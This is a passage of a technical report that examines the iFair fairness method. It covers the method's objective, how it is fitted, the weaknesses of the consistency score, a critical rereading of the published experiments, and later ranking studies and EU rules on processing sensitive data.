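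Proxies for protected attributes, such as a postcode that reveals race, are harder to deal with. Lahoti argues in the thesis that the two losses together reduce their influence. Using few prototypes pushes correlated columns onto the same prototypes, and the fairness loss then favours low weights for the proxies. This argument has some merit, because a large weight on postcode pulls people towards prototypes that differ in race, and the resulting gap in the race column adds to the distance between representations but not to the target.

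But the target treats postcode as a permitted attribute, and the code counts it as fully as work experience, so the fairness loss also penalises a representation that removes differences in postcode. No term in the objective measures correlation with a protected attribute, and if the user marks no column as protected, a proxy and a qualification differ only in how well compression preserves them. The argument in the thesis therefore describes a tendency whose strength depends on the data. In tests by iFair's developers, a classifier recovered protected attributes less accurately from iFair's representations than from data with those columns deleted.

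The toolkit also contains gFair, a variant of iFair for group fairness. According to Xu and colleagues, gFair brings similar people from different groups close together and preserves relative distances only within each group. So the pairwise loss can serve different ideas of fairness, depending on which pairs it compares and how it constrains their distances.

### Fitting the prototypes and the weights

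Fitting iFair means finding K prototypes with m values each, plus m weights, for a total of m(K + 1) numbers. That is 649 numbers for the Xing data with ten prototypes, and 13,361 for COMPAS, a 431-column dataset on defendants, with 30 prototypes.

Lahoti and colleagues minimise the loss with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm. From a starting guess, it repeatedly moves in a direction that lowers the loss, using its last few steps to estimate how quickly the slope is changing and therefore how far to move. It stops when small changes no longer help. The stopping point may be better than nearby points but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting guess, and the researchers kept the best of three runs.

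The two versions of iFair in the experiments differ only in this starting guess. iFair-a starts every column weight at a random value between 0 and 1. iFair-b does the same for permitted columns but starts the weights of protected columns near zero, because these attributes should not affect how similar two people are. The researchers avoided exact zeros to allow some slack in the computation. They found that the near-zero start gave fairer representations, and the thesis presents it as the standard procedure.

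iFair-b nearly ignores protected attributes at the start of fitting, but not necessarily afterwards. In the toolkit's code, protected weights start at 0.0001, and fitting may then move them anywhere between 0 and 1, like all the others. For the two candidates, it may raise the gender weight, because the combined loss is lowest at a weight of just under 0.2 if λ and μ are both 1 and the prototypes stay where they are. The candidates' shares on the second prototype are then about 0.65 and 0.68 instead of equal.

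A larger μ brings the best weight closer to zero, but in this example the weight never reaches zero. Raising it slightly above zero immediately reduces the reconstruction loss and hardly increases the fairness loss, which is the square of a tiny gap. The example has only two people and fixed prototypes, so real data may behave differently. To keep gender from directly influencing the shares, it is safer to fix its weight at zero than to rely on its starting value.

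The fairness loss also makes fitting computationally demanding because it runs over all pairs of people, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people. The 2019 paper mentions avoiding the quadratic number of comparisons between records by comparing records only with prototypes, but Lahoti's thesis makes clearer that this applies to calculating the shares. Xing's 2,240 candidates form 2.5 million pairs. The 48,842 people in the Census income data, another test dataset, form 1.2 billion, and a training set of one third of them would still have about 130 million.

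The toolkit's code multiplies this computation because it gives the optimiser no formula for the slope of the loss. The optimiser instead changes each number by 0.001 in turn and computes the loss again. With 649 numbers, each estimate of the slope takes 650 evaluations of the loss, each over all pairs. Xu and colleagues warn that some models in the toolkit are new implementations that may perform differently from the originals, so the 2019 experiments may have run faster.

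Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026) adapt data-rewriting methods to equalise intersectional groups, which combine attributes such as gender and ethnicity. The number of these groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, which makes optimisation computationally intensive. iFair's losses do not refer to groups, so an extra protected attribute only adds columns to the table.

### A candidate who was not in the training data

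After fitting, rewriting a new record takes little computation. The software rescales the record in the same way as the training data, computes its distances to the K prototypes, converts those distances into shares, and blends the prototypes in those proportions. It doesn't have to use the other applicants' records or repeat the fitting.

Suppose a third candidate, (0.5, 0.5, 0), applies after iFair has learned the two prototypes above with a gender weight of 0. The candidate's distances are 0.707 to the first prototype and 2.121 to the second, so the second prototype's share is 0.196 and the representation is (0.391, 0.391, 0.196). Any classifier or ranker already trained on such representations can score this one immediately.

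However, the fairness loss did not include the new candidate. Fitting made the distances match as well as possible for the training pairs, and whether they also match for new candidates depends on how much those candidates resemble the people in the training data.

### Departures from the 2012 definition

Lahoti and colleagues present iFair as a follow-up to the definition by Dwork and colleagues, but they write a condition of their own. A rewriting φ is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

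|d(φ(x_i), φ(x_j)) − d(x_i*, x_j*)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. This condition applies to people's representations instead of their outcome probabilities. Lotteries also drop out. The softmax shares look like probabilities, and Lahoti and colleagues call them that, but iFair never draws a prototype at random. It blends all of them in fixed proportions, so the same record always gets the same representation.

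iFair's target distance leaves out protected attributes, and Lahoti and colleagues say that they chose this deliberately. The 2012 definition accepts any distance, including one that takes group membership into account. A regulator who believed that a given test score understates the ability of students from poor schools could build that belief into d. With iFair, if the type of school is a protected attribute, two students with the same score and otherwise identical permitted attributes are at distance zero, and students whose scores differ are at a distance even if the regulator considers them equally able. LFR's separate weights for each group left some room for such a correction.

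The Lipschitz condition sets only an upper limit on the distance between two people's outcomes, whereas iFair requires the distances between people to stay the same to within ε. A representation therefore cannot separate similar people or merge dissimilar ones. This rules out giving everyone the same representation, provided that some people are further apart than ε, but it can also penalise changes that harm nobody.

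iFair's fairness loss depends on how much the distance between two candidates changes, regardless of whether it grows or shrinks. In the example with a gender weight of 0, a fourth candidate with (1, 1.5, 0) would have more education than experience and be 0.71 away from the candidate with (1.5, 1, 0). Each prototype is equally far from both candidates, so they get the same representation. An upper limit on distances would allow this merger, but the merger adds 0.5 to iFair's fairness loss each time the pair appears in the sum. The distance between the candidates with (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1, 0) grows from 1.12 in the original data to 1.33 after rewriting. The Lipschitz condition limits increases in distance, but this increase adds only 0.04 to iFair's loss.

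The largest gap is between iFair's definition and its objective. The definition covers every pair, but nobody chooses ε, and fitting minimises a sum. Suppose there are 1,000 people and each of the 499,500 pairs is off by 0.05. The fairness loss is then about 2,500, since the sum counts each pair twice. One pair that is off by a full 1 adds only 2. Squaring gives large discrepancies more weight, but two people can still end up much further apart than they should while the overall loss is low. In the linear program, by contrast, a single violated pair rules out a solution.

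Some guarantees for individual pairs follow from the formulas, although Lahoti and colleagues do not state them. If the protected weights are exactly zero, two people with identical permitted attributes always get identical representations. For people who are only similar, a bound can be derived when there are two prototypes. If two people's records are a distance d apart, their distances to each prototype can differ by at most d, so the gap between a person's two prototype distances can differ by at most 2d from one person to the other. The softmax shares change at most a quarter as fast as that gap, so they can differ by at most d/2. The distance between the two representations is therefore at most d/2 times the distance between the prototypes. In the example, the prototypes are 2.83 apart, so rewriting can increase the distance between two candidates by a factor of at most 1.41. This factor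 depends on where fitting places the prototypes, so the user cannot choose it in advance and can only calculate it after fitting.

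## The authors' tests of iFair and the score they used

iFair's formulas guarantee little about any particular pair of people, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments. Lahoti and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and on five real datasets. They measured individual fairness with the consistency score, yNN, which is one minus the average gap between a person's predicted outcome and those of the nearest neighbours.

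### How the consistency score works

Write ŷ_i for the predicted outcome of person i and N(i) for the k people whose records are nearest to that person's. Among n people, the score is

yNN = 1 − (1/(nk)) Σ_i Σ_{j in N(i)} |ŷ_i − ŷ_j|.

The predictions came from a model trained on the representation, but Lahoti and colleagues used the original records, without the protected columns, to find the ten neighbours. A method therefore can't raise its score by changing who counts as a neighbour.

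Suppose applicants A to F have 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 years of experience, and each has two neighbours. A, B and C are then one another's neighbours, and so are D, E and F. If an employer invites everyone except A and B, then A and B each differ from one of their two neighbours, an average gap of 0.5. C differs from both, a gap of 1. The other three have no gap, so the average over all six is 2/6 and the score is 0.67. Other predictions give these scores:

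| Predictions for A, B, C, D, E, F | yNN |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.51, 0.53, 0.55, 0.57, 0.58, 0.59 | 0.98 |

The formula doesn't include merit, so inviting only the three least experienced applicants gives a perfect score of 1, just as inviting only the three most experienced does. Any constant prediction also scores 1, because every gap is then zero. This means the college admissions system in *What's fair about individual fairness* that rejects everybody would score 1.

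The last two rows show a problem specific to rankings. Both sets of predictions put the applicants in the same order, but the second set covers only a tenth of the range, and its consistency score is 0.98 instead of 0.80. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that consistency can't be measured directly on a ranking, so they apply the formula to the predicted scores before sorting. A high consistency score therefore doesn't guarantee that similar candidates end up near each other in the list, and their complaint about Xing was that similar candidates were ranked far apart.

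A score below 1 is not always a sign of unfairness either. Sometimes one person repays a loan and a similar person defaults, so a classifier that got every label right would usually score below 1. A gain in consistency means little unless we also know how utility changed.

Zemel and colleagues introduced the score in 2013, and Lahoti and colleagues say they fixed a minor bug in the formula. The version in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, compares each person with the average of the neighbours' outcomes and uses five neighbours by default. Averaging makes no difference for yes-or-no predictions, but it can change the score for probabilities, because neighbours with higher and lower predictions can cancel out in AIF360's version but not in iFair's. The distance measure also varies. The survey *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes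 the score with Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences column by column, while *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses straight-line distance. Consistency scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if these details match.

The distance can also produce odd neighbours. In a yes-or-no column that is true of only 1 percent of people, iFair's rescaling puts yes and no about ten standard deviations apart. If the search for neighbours uses the rescaled columns, a defendant with one rare attribute is far from everybody who lacks it, however similar they are otherwise. COMPAS, with 431 columns for 6,901 people, probably has many such attributes.

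### A synthetic test

Lahoti and colleagues began with 100 invented people, each with two permitted attributes, X1 and X2, a yes-or-no label and a protected attribute, A. They drew X1 and X2 from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions. The two attributes are unrelated in one distribution and rise together almost perfectly in the other. They then made three versions of the data that differed only in A. They set A to 1 for about 30 percent of people at random in the first version, for people with a low X1 in the second, and for people with a low X2 in the third. This made X1 a proxy for A in the second version and X2 a proxy in the third.

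iFair's representations stayed nearly the same across the three versions, while LFR's changed markedly. With both methods tuned for consistency, classifiers trained on iFair's representations did better on accuracy, consistency and equality of opportunity, and those trained on LFR's did better on statistical parity.

Much of this follows from the two methods' objectives. LFR's parity loss compares the groups, so moving people between groups changes the objective LFR minimises. In iFair, moving them changes only one column of the data, and the fitted distance may give that column little weight. Lahoti and colleagues conclude more broadly that utility conflicts less with individual fairness than with group fairness, but a hundred synthetic points are weak evidence for that.

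### Five real datasets

| Dataset | Records | Columns | Protected attribute | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,901 | 431 | race | whether a defendant reoffends |
| Census | 48,842 | 101 | gender | income above $50,000 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 67 | age | creditworthiness |
| Xing | 2,240 | 59 | gender | a score from experience, education and profile views |
| Airbnb | 27,597 | 33 | host's gender | rating/price |

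The first three datasets are for classification and the last two for ranking. The Airbnb data cover listings in five American cities, and the researchers inferred each host's gender from lists of common first names. They built 43 queries from combinations of city, neighbourhood and type of home, keeping those with at least ten listings. For Xing, they used the 57 job searches that Zehlike and colleagues collected.

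They split each dataset at random into a part for fitting, a part for choosing the settings and a part for testing. The downstream models were simple ones: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, and linear regression for the ranking scores. They trained these models on iFair's representations and on several alternatives:

- the original data, with all columns
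- "masked" data, without the protected columns
- a compressed table from singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way of reducing a table's rank with the least squared error, with and without the protected columns
- LFR's representations, for classification only.

For ranking, they also compared iFair with FA\*IR.

iFair and LFR have settings that trade one goal against another, so the researchers tuned each in three ways: for the highest AUC, for the highest consistency, and for the highest harmonic mean of the two. (The harmonic mean is twice the product of two numbers divided by their sum, and it stays close to the lower one.) They called the last choice "Optimal". They reported only the best of three runs for every method and setting, without averages or spreads, so a difference of one or two hundredths between methods may be luck.

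### Classification: what the gain in consistency cost

The table gives the results on the original data and under "Optimal" tuning. The harmonic means in the last column were calculated for this report from the published, rounded figures.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | AUC | yNN | Harmonic mean of AUC and yNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Original data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| COMPAS | LFR | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
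| COMPAS | iFair-a | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| COMPAS | iFair-b | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Census | Original data | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Census | LFR | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Census | iFair-a | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Census | iFair-b | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Credit | Original data | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Credit | LFR | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Credit | iFair-a | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
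| Credit | iFair-b | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

On COMPAS, iFair-b raised consistency from 0.84 to 0.89, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.59. Lahoti and colleagues describe this as a 6 percent improvement in consistency and a 10 percent drop in accuracy. Calculated the same way, consistency rose 3.3 percent on Census while accuracy fell 7 percent, and it rose 9 percent on Credit while accuracy fell only 1.3 percent.

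The Credit result is less impressive than it looks, because accuracy is a poor guide on that dataset. The creditworthy make up 67 percent of one age group and 72 percent of the other, so a model that approved everybody would be right about 70 percent of the time. iFair-b is right 73 percent of the time, which is barely better. In the Census data, about three quarters of people earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everybody would be about 75 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent for iFair-b.

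AUC is more revealing because a constant prediction scores 0.5 whatever the mix of labels. iFair-b lowered it from 0.65 to 0.58 on COMPAS, from 0.77 to 0.65 on Census and from 0.66 to 0.59 on Credit. The classifiers therefore lost 44 to 47 percent of their advantage over guessing, measured as AUC above 0.5. Their inconsistency, measured as the average gap between neighbours' predictions (one minus yNN), fell by a smaller share, 30 to 32 percent.

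Whether that is a bad exchange depends partly on what ŷ was. If it was a probability, an engineer could shrink every gap by 30 percent by moving all predictions 30 percent of the way towards their average. This would keep the predictions in the same order, so the AUC wouldn't change. If ŷ was a yes-or-no label, this wouldn't work. Judging by the Census figures, ŷ may have been a label. Zhao and Ng got an AUC of 0.88 from a neural network's probabilities on much the same data, well above the 0.77 that Lahoti and colleagues report for the original records.

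Tuned for consistency alone, LFR and both versions of iFair reached a yNN of 0.95 to 1.00, but their AUC was between 0.51 and 0.53, so the classifiers could barely tell people apart. On Census, LFR's classifier had a yNN of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.76, which is the accuracy a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone, so the tuning had in effect produced a constant rule.

Lahoti and colleagues also plotted AUC against consistency for the masked and compressed data. Deleting the protected columns improved consistency somewhat, as did SVD, except on COMPAS, where SVD failed completely. They interpret the remaining inconsistency as unfairness hidden in correlated attributes. They may be partly right, but neighbours also differ in attributes that are legitimately relevant to the decision, and yNN counts both kinds of difference.

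### Whether iFair beats LFR

Lahoti and colleagues say that both versions of iFair outperform LFR "by achieving significantly better individual fairness", with equal or better utility. Their table supports this only if utility means accuracy, and even then not in every case.

LFR clearly leads on Census by the harmonic mean, the criterion they used for tuning, with 0.83 against 0.77 for iFair-b. iFair-b is ahead by about 0.01 on COMPAS, and the methods are level on Credit. The Census gap comes from AUC, where iFair-b is 11 points lower than LFR, while its consistency is only one point higher. Even when tuned for AUC alone, iFair-b still gets an AUC of 0.65 on Census, against 0.77 for LFR. iFair has no access to the labels while it learns, so it cannot learn which parts of a record predict income, whereas LFR's prediction loss depends directly on the labels.

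iFair has the better of it elsewhere. On Credit, it is much more consistent than LFR (0.85 for iFair-b and 0.90 for iFair-a, against 0.77) and slightly more accurate, though its AUC is lower. On COMPAS with tuning for AUC alone, LFR and iFair-b have nearly the same AUC, 0.59 and 0.58, but iFair-b's consistency is 0.88 and LFR's only 0.79. A user who needs one representation for tasks that nobody has specified yet may also accept a lower AUC, since LFR needs a label before it can start.

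Lahoti and colleagues call iFair-b the overall winner because it was Pareto-optimal on all three datasets, apart from the extremes. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. This standard is easy to meet, and on Census iFair-b meets it against LFR through that one-point advantage in consistency.

iFair-b compares less well with the original data than with LFR. The original data have a higher harmonic mean on COMPAS (0.73 against 0.70), Census (0.83 against 0.77) and Credit (0.72 against 0.70), so by the tuning criterion an engineer would do better to leave the records unchanged. The harmonic mean is a crude way to combine the two numbers, and someone who cares mostly about consistency could reasonably choose differently. But the claim that iFair reconciles fairness with utility depends on how the two are weighted, and the weighting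 used in the paper doesn't favour iFair.

### Effects on groups

iFair's objective contains no group measure, but Lahoti and colleagues expected it to help groups indirectly by removing information about protected attributes. They report improvements of more than 10 percentage points. On a scale where 1 means equal rates, iFair-b with "Optimal" tuning raised equality of opportunity from 0.70 to 0.83 on COMPAS and from 0.82 to 0.97 on Credit. Statistical parity rose by similar amounts. On Census, however, parity rose only from 0.81 to 0.85, and equality of opportunity fell from 0.90 to 0.78.

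Some of the gains may come from predictions that vary less from person to person. A classifier that gives everyone the same prediction has equal rates for every group, and the settings tuned for consistency alone, with AUCs near 0.5, have parity scores of 0.98 to 1.00. On Census, LFR's parity of 0.74 was lower than with the original data, although LFR has a loss term meant to improve parity. Parity was not a criterion in the tuning, so the chosen setting may well have given that term little or no weight.

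The researchers also tested how much the representations reveal about group membership. They trained a logistic regression to predict the protected group from the masked data, from LFR's representations and from iFair-b's. On all five datasets, the prediction was substantially less accurate with iFair-b than with the masked data, which still allowed fairly good guesses. (LFR was not applicable to Xing and Airbnb.)

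This is decent evidence that iFair blurs proxies, but it doesn't establish that the information is gone. Logistic regression finds only patterns that a weighted sum can express, and a more flexible model might recover more. The test also doesn't measure what other information was lost. A representation that lost much of what predicts income or reoffending would probably also lose some of what predicts gender or race, and one that gave everybody the same record would pass the test perfectly.

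### Ranking on Xing and Airbnb

The target in these tests was each candidate's true score, not Xing's own order. This score was a weighted sum of work experience, education and profile views, with equal weights in the main experiment. Mean average precision (MAP) covers the top ten places and averages over the queries.

| Data | Method | MAP | Kendall's tau | yNN | Protected candidates in top ten |
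|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing | Original data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 32.50% |
| Xing | Masked data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 32.68% |
| Xing | SVD | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 31.79% |
| Xing | FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 38.21% |
| Xing | FA\*IR, p = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 48.57% |
| Xing | iFair-b | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 31.07% |
| Airbnb | Original data | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 47.44% |
| Airbnb | Masked data | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 47.44% |
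| Airbnb | SVD | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 48.37% |
| Airbnb | FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 48.60% |
| Airbnb | FA\*IR, p = 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 51.16% |
| Airbnb | iFair-b | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 49.07% |

On Xing, iFair-b raised consistency from 0.93 to a perfect 1.00, while Kendall's tau fell from 1.00 to 0.57. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.57 means about 21 percent of candidate pairs are in the wrong order. In a list of forty candidates, that is nearly 170 of the 780 pairs.

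Linear regression achieves perfect utility on the original data because the target is a weighted sum of three columns in the table, and the model only has to find the weights. This true score does not use gender, and two candidates with the same experience, education and views always get the same score. The ranking on the masked data reproduces the true score, yet its consistency is only 0.93. The missing 0.07 therefore comes from score differences between candidates whose qualifications are close but not equal, and iFair reached 1.00 by removing those differences. Profile views may carry bias, but this experiment contained no direct use of gender for iFair to correct.

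Ten neighbours is also a lot for a Xing query, which has at most forty candidates. If the neighbours come from the same query, they make up at least a quarter of the candidates, and some will not be very similar.

Lahoti and colleagues checked whether the result depends on the weights in the true score, and published seven combinations:

| Weight on experience | Weight on education | Weight on views | MAP | Kendall's tau | yNN | Protected candidates in top ten |
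|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 31.07% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 35.54% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 31.07% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 31.07% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 33.57% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 31.07% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 31.07% |

They conclude that the weights have no significant effect, but the table can also be read less favorably. In five of the seven rows, consistency is 1.00 and the share of protected candidates is identical to two decimals (31.07 percent), although the weights range from ignoring experience to ignoring education. All the shares fit a total of 560 top-ten places, or 56 queries, so one of the 57 seems to have dropped out. In each of those five rows, iFair gives 174 of the 560 places to protected candidates, while the number in the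 true top tens varies between 183 and 188.

The predicted scores were probably nearly equal and in much the same order whatever the target was. A yNN that rounds to 1.00 means an average gap of at most 0.005 between neighbours' scores, at least thirteen times smaller than with the exact scores. Squeezing all the scores together would produce this without bringing anybody closer in the list, as in the example with six applicants. The two exceptions are the rows in which profile views have no weight, so the effect seems related to that column. The tables don't give the spread of the predicted scores, which would show whether this explanation is right.

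Compression alone doesn't explain the result. SVD reduced utility on Xing about as much as iFair did, with a tau of 0.59, but its consistency fell to 0.81. iFair's fairness loss, or the way it blends prototypes, must also have made a difference.

The Airbnb results are more ordinary. Consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.80, while tau fell from 0.53 to 0.45 and MAP fell from 0.68 to 0.60. No score is close to 1, so flatness is less of a worry. Consistency rose by roughly as much as each utility measure fell.

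FA\*IR raised the share of protected candidates, as its designers intended, but did not make the scores more consistent. Lahoti and colleagues take this as support for treating individual fairness as a separate objective. The comparison is a little unfair to FA\*IR, which produces a ranking without changing any scores. They had to modify it to get a yNN, so whenever FA\*IR promoted a protected candidate, they replaced that candidate's score with one interpolated from the scores around it. The drop to 0.85 at p = 0.9 therefore depends partly on this interpolation. They also ran FA\*IR on iFair's output to enforce a chosen share of protected candidates.

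### Newer measures

Later researchers still compare people with their neighbours but combine the results differently. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu made the main criticism of the consistency score in *Beyond Consistency* (2025). According to the summary in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026), averaging can hide unfairness to individuals, and the score is sensitive to the underlying distance. The 2026 paper still uses the score, partly because it takes less computation than checking all pairs.

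Waller and colleagues start from a separate score for each person,

c_i = 1 − |ŷ_i − average of ŷ over the k nearest neighbours|.

For yes-or-no decisions, c_i is the share of neighbours who got the same decision as person i. The usual consistency score is the average of these values. Zhao and Ng give the two summaries that Waller and colleagues propose instead, both of which depend on a threshold δ, such as 0.5:

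- The Proportional Consistency Score (PCS) is the share of people whose c_i is at least δ.
- The Balanced Conditioned Consistency (BCC) adds up c_i only for those people, then divides by the number of all people.

Suppose two classifiers each decide on ten people, with five neighbours per person. With the first, everyone gets the same decision as four of their five neighbours, so every c_i is 0.8. With the second, seven people have a c_i of 1, two have 0.4 and one has 0.2. Both classifiers average 0.8, but PCS is 1 for the first and 0.7 for the second, and BCC is 0.8 for the first and 0.7 for the second. PCS and BCC are lower for the second classifier because it treats three people differently from most of their neighbours, which the plain average does not reflect.

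Zhao and Ng's local predictive consistency compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. It uses probabilities instead of labels, and it counts everyone within a radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours, giving closer people more weight. A natural summary is the violation rate, the share of people whose prediction differs from this average by more than a chosen tolerance.

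Nearest-neighbour scores always find k neighbours, even for someone who resembles nobody. The radius avoids this, but a person with no one inside it is compared only with themselves, so their gap is zero and they look perfectly treated. Zhao and Ng therefore report coverage, the share of people with at least one neighbour other than themselves. It was 98.5 percent on the census data and 99.7 percent on COMPAS, but only about 75 percent on a small dataset of heart-attack patients, where a low violation rate would be much weaker evidence of fair treatment.

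Deviations can still cancel in a weighted average, so Zhao and Ng add a check that averages the absolute differences between all pairs inside the radius, much as Lahoti and colleagues' formula does. When Zhao and Ng trained models to reduce the gaps, the pairwise differences shrank too. With the strongest penalty, they fell by 25 percent on the census data and by 68 percent on COMPAS, so cancellation alone does not explain the smaller gaps.

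They also tried training penalties that focus on the people with the largest gaps. In a test that predicted salaries, a penalty on the average gap left 7.6 percent of people above the tolerance. A penalty that approximated the largest gap left 1.3 percent above it, but raised the average error in predicted salary from about 8,200 to 10,900.

The measures can disagree about who those individuals are. Zhao and Ng ranked people under the same classifier by their own score and by that of Waller and colleagues. The rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.29 on the census data and about −0.04, or no agreement, on COMPAS. One defendant in COMPAS had a predicted probability of 0.96 and the same label as all five neighbours, so c_i was a perfect 1, but by Zhao and Ng's measure this person was among the 1 percent treated most inconsistently. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.96 get the same label, while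 0.49 and 0.51 get different ones. A person's score can also change when other people enter or leave the comparison group, even if their own prediction stays the same. Anyone using such a score to support a complaint would first have to defend the choice of measure and comparison group.

In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) ask how to choose between classifiers when none is perfectly fair. They adapt scores of individual unfairness to also measure how harm is distributed between subgroups. Their approach keeps the evidence of harm to each individual, which they suggest could help people contest decisions.

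A model that makes the same prediction for everyone still gets a perfect value on the summaries by Waller and colleagues and the gaps of Zhao and Ng, because every person then agrees with every neighbour. This is the defect that matters most for iFair's results. On COMPAS, Zhao and Ng's strongest penalty raised average consistency from 0.88 to 0.99 and PCS from 0.90 to 0.99, while AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On the census data, the same penalty raised average consistency from 0.89 to 0.95, while AUC fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. Judged without AUC, the COMPAS model would look more successful than the census model.

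## Later tests in ranking and screening job applicants

Lahoti and colleagues tested iFair with simple linear models and chose the comparison methods themselves. Researchers led by Clara Rus at the University of Amsterdam have since run iFair on job data twice, with a different ranking model and other comparison methods. Another group compared iFair with a much faster method for making classifiers consistent. Recruiters have also begun to use language models to assess CVs. These models process text instead of table columns, so they need different tests and remedies.

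### Legal limits on sensitive data

Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024), in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, start from the legal problem that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin. FA\*IR re-ranks each list to include enough protected candidates, so it needs data on who is protected every time it runs.

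An engineer can use sensitive attributes offline to correct the training data, which can be lawfully collected data or synthetic records with realistic proportions. A ranker trained on the corrected data then scores real applicants without knowing their sensitive attributes. Adding a fairness term to the ranker's training objective has the same advantage, but the engineer must choose an exact definition of fairness to optimise. European law gives no numerical minimum to aim for, unlike the American "80% rule", which compares groups' selection rates.

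The prohibition doesn't cover gender or age, so the legal argument made by Rus and colleagues matters more for ethnicity or religion, but they tested only gender. iFair fits the argument only if the fitted weight on each protected column is exactly zero, because otherwise the software needs that column to compute a new applicant's shares.

The EU loosened the rules in July 2026. Until then, the AI Act let only the providers (developers) of high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, such as employers, and to other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

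- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example through pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

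The extension permits employers to look for bias but doesn't require them to. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems of this kind now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

These conditions seem to suit a one-off correction of training data better than permanent re-ranking. An employer that re-ranked every shortlist by ethnicity would need each applicant's ethnicity for as long as it kept hiring, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete that data. The article doesn't directly address this case.

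### iFair against LFR, CIF-Rank and FA\*IR

The 2024 comparison by Rus and colleagues included three methods that change the data (iFair, LFR and CIF-Rank) and one that changes the output (FA\*IR). CIF-Rank estimates what a candidate's record would look like if they belonged to another group. The user supplies a diagram of causes, which in this study had arrows from gender and nationality to the candidate's features and score, and from the features to the score. The software then estimates how much group membership changes the score, both directly and through the features.

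Suppose women score 3 points lower than men, 2 points because of shorter recorded experience and 1 point as a direct effect of gender. With men as the reference group, CIF-Rank adds 3 points to every woman's score. Everyone in a group gets the same correction, so the order within each group stays the same and a recruiter can explain every change.

The direction of bias differs between occupations. In *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment* (2023), Rus, de Rijke and Yates estimated one correction for all occupations. It raised the share of only one group, European men, in fields including surgery and software. In 2024 they therefore applied each method to each occupation separately.

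One of the two datasets, BIOS, consists of real web biographies of people in 28 occupations. The features are the length of the text, its number of words and how often it names the occupation. The score to predict is the similarity between the occupation's title and the biography according to word2vec, a technique that represents words as lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. The researchers used word2vec to simulate a biased ranking because it tends to reproduce stereotypes. The other dataset is the Xing collection, with a score based on education, experience and profile views. The researchers dropped searches whose results were all one gender, which left 44.

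The ranker was RankNet, a neural network that learns from pairs of candidates. It gives each candidate a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the first candidate should rank above the second. Training adjusts the network to make these probabilities match the order in the training data. The results are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Data | Method | NDCG@10 | Under-represented gender in top ten | Individual fairness |
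|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing | Original data | 0.57 | 30% | 0.85 |
| Xing | CIF-Rank | 0.79 | 32% | 0.86 |
| Xing | LFR | 0.70 | 32% | 0.85 |
| Xing | iFair | 0.97 | 30% | 0.85 |
| Xing | FA\*IR, p = 0.5 | 0.98 | 38% | 0.85 |
| Xing | FA\*IR, p = 0.9 | 0.93 | 38% | 0.85 |
| BIOS | Original data | 0.86 | 20% | 0.72 |
| BIOS | CIF-Rank | 0.93 | 22% | 0.72 |
| BIOS | LFR | 0.77 | 26% | 0.72 |
| BIOS | iFair | 0.52 | 27% | 0.72 |
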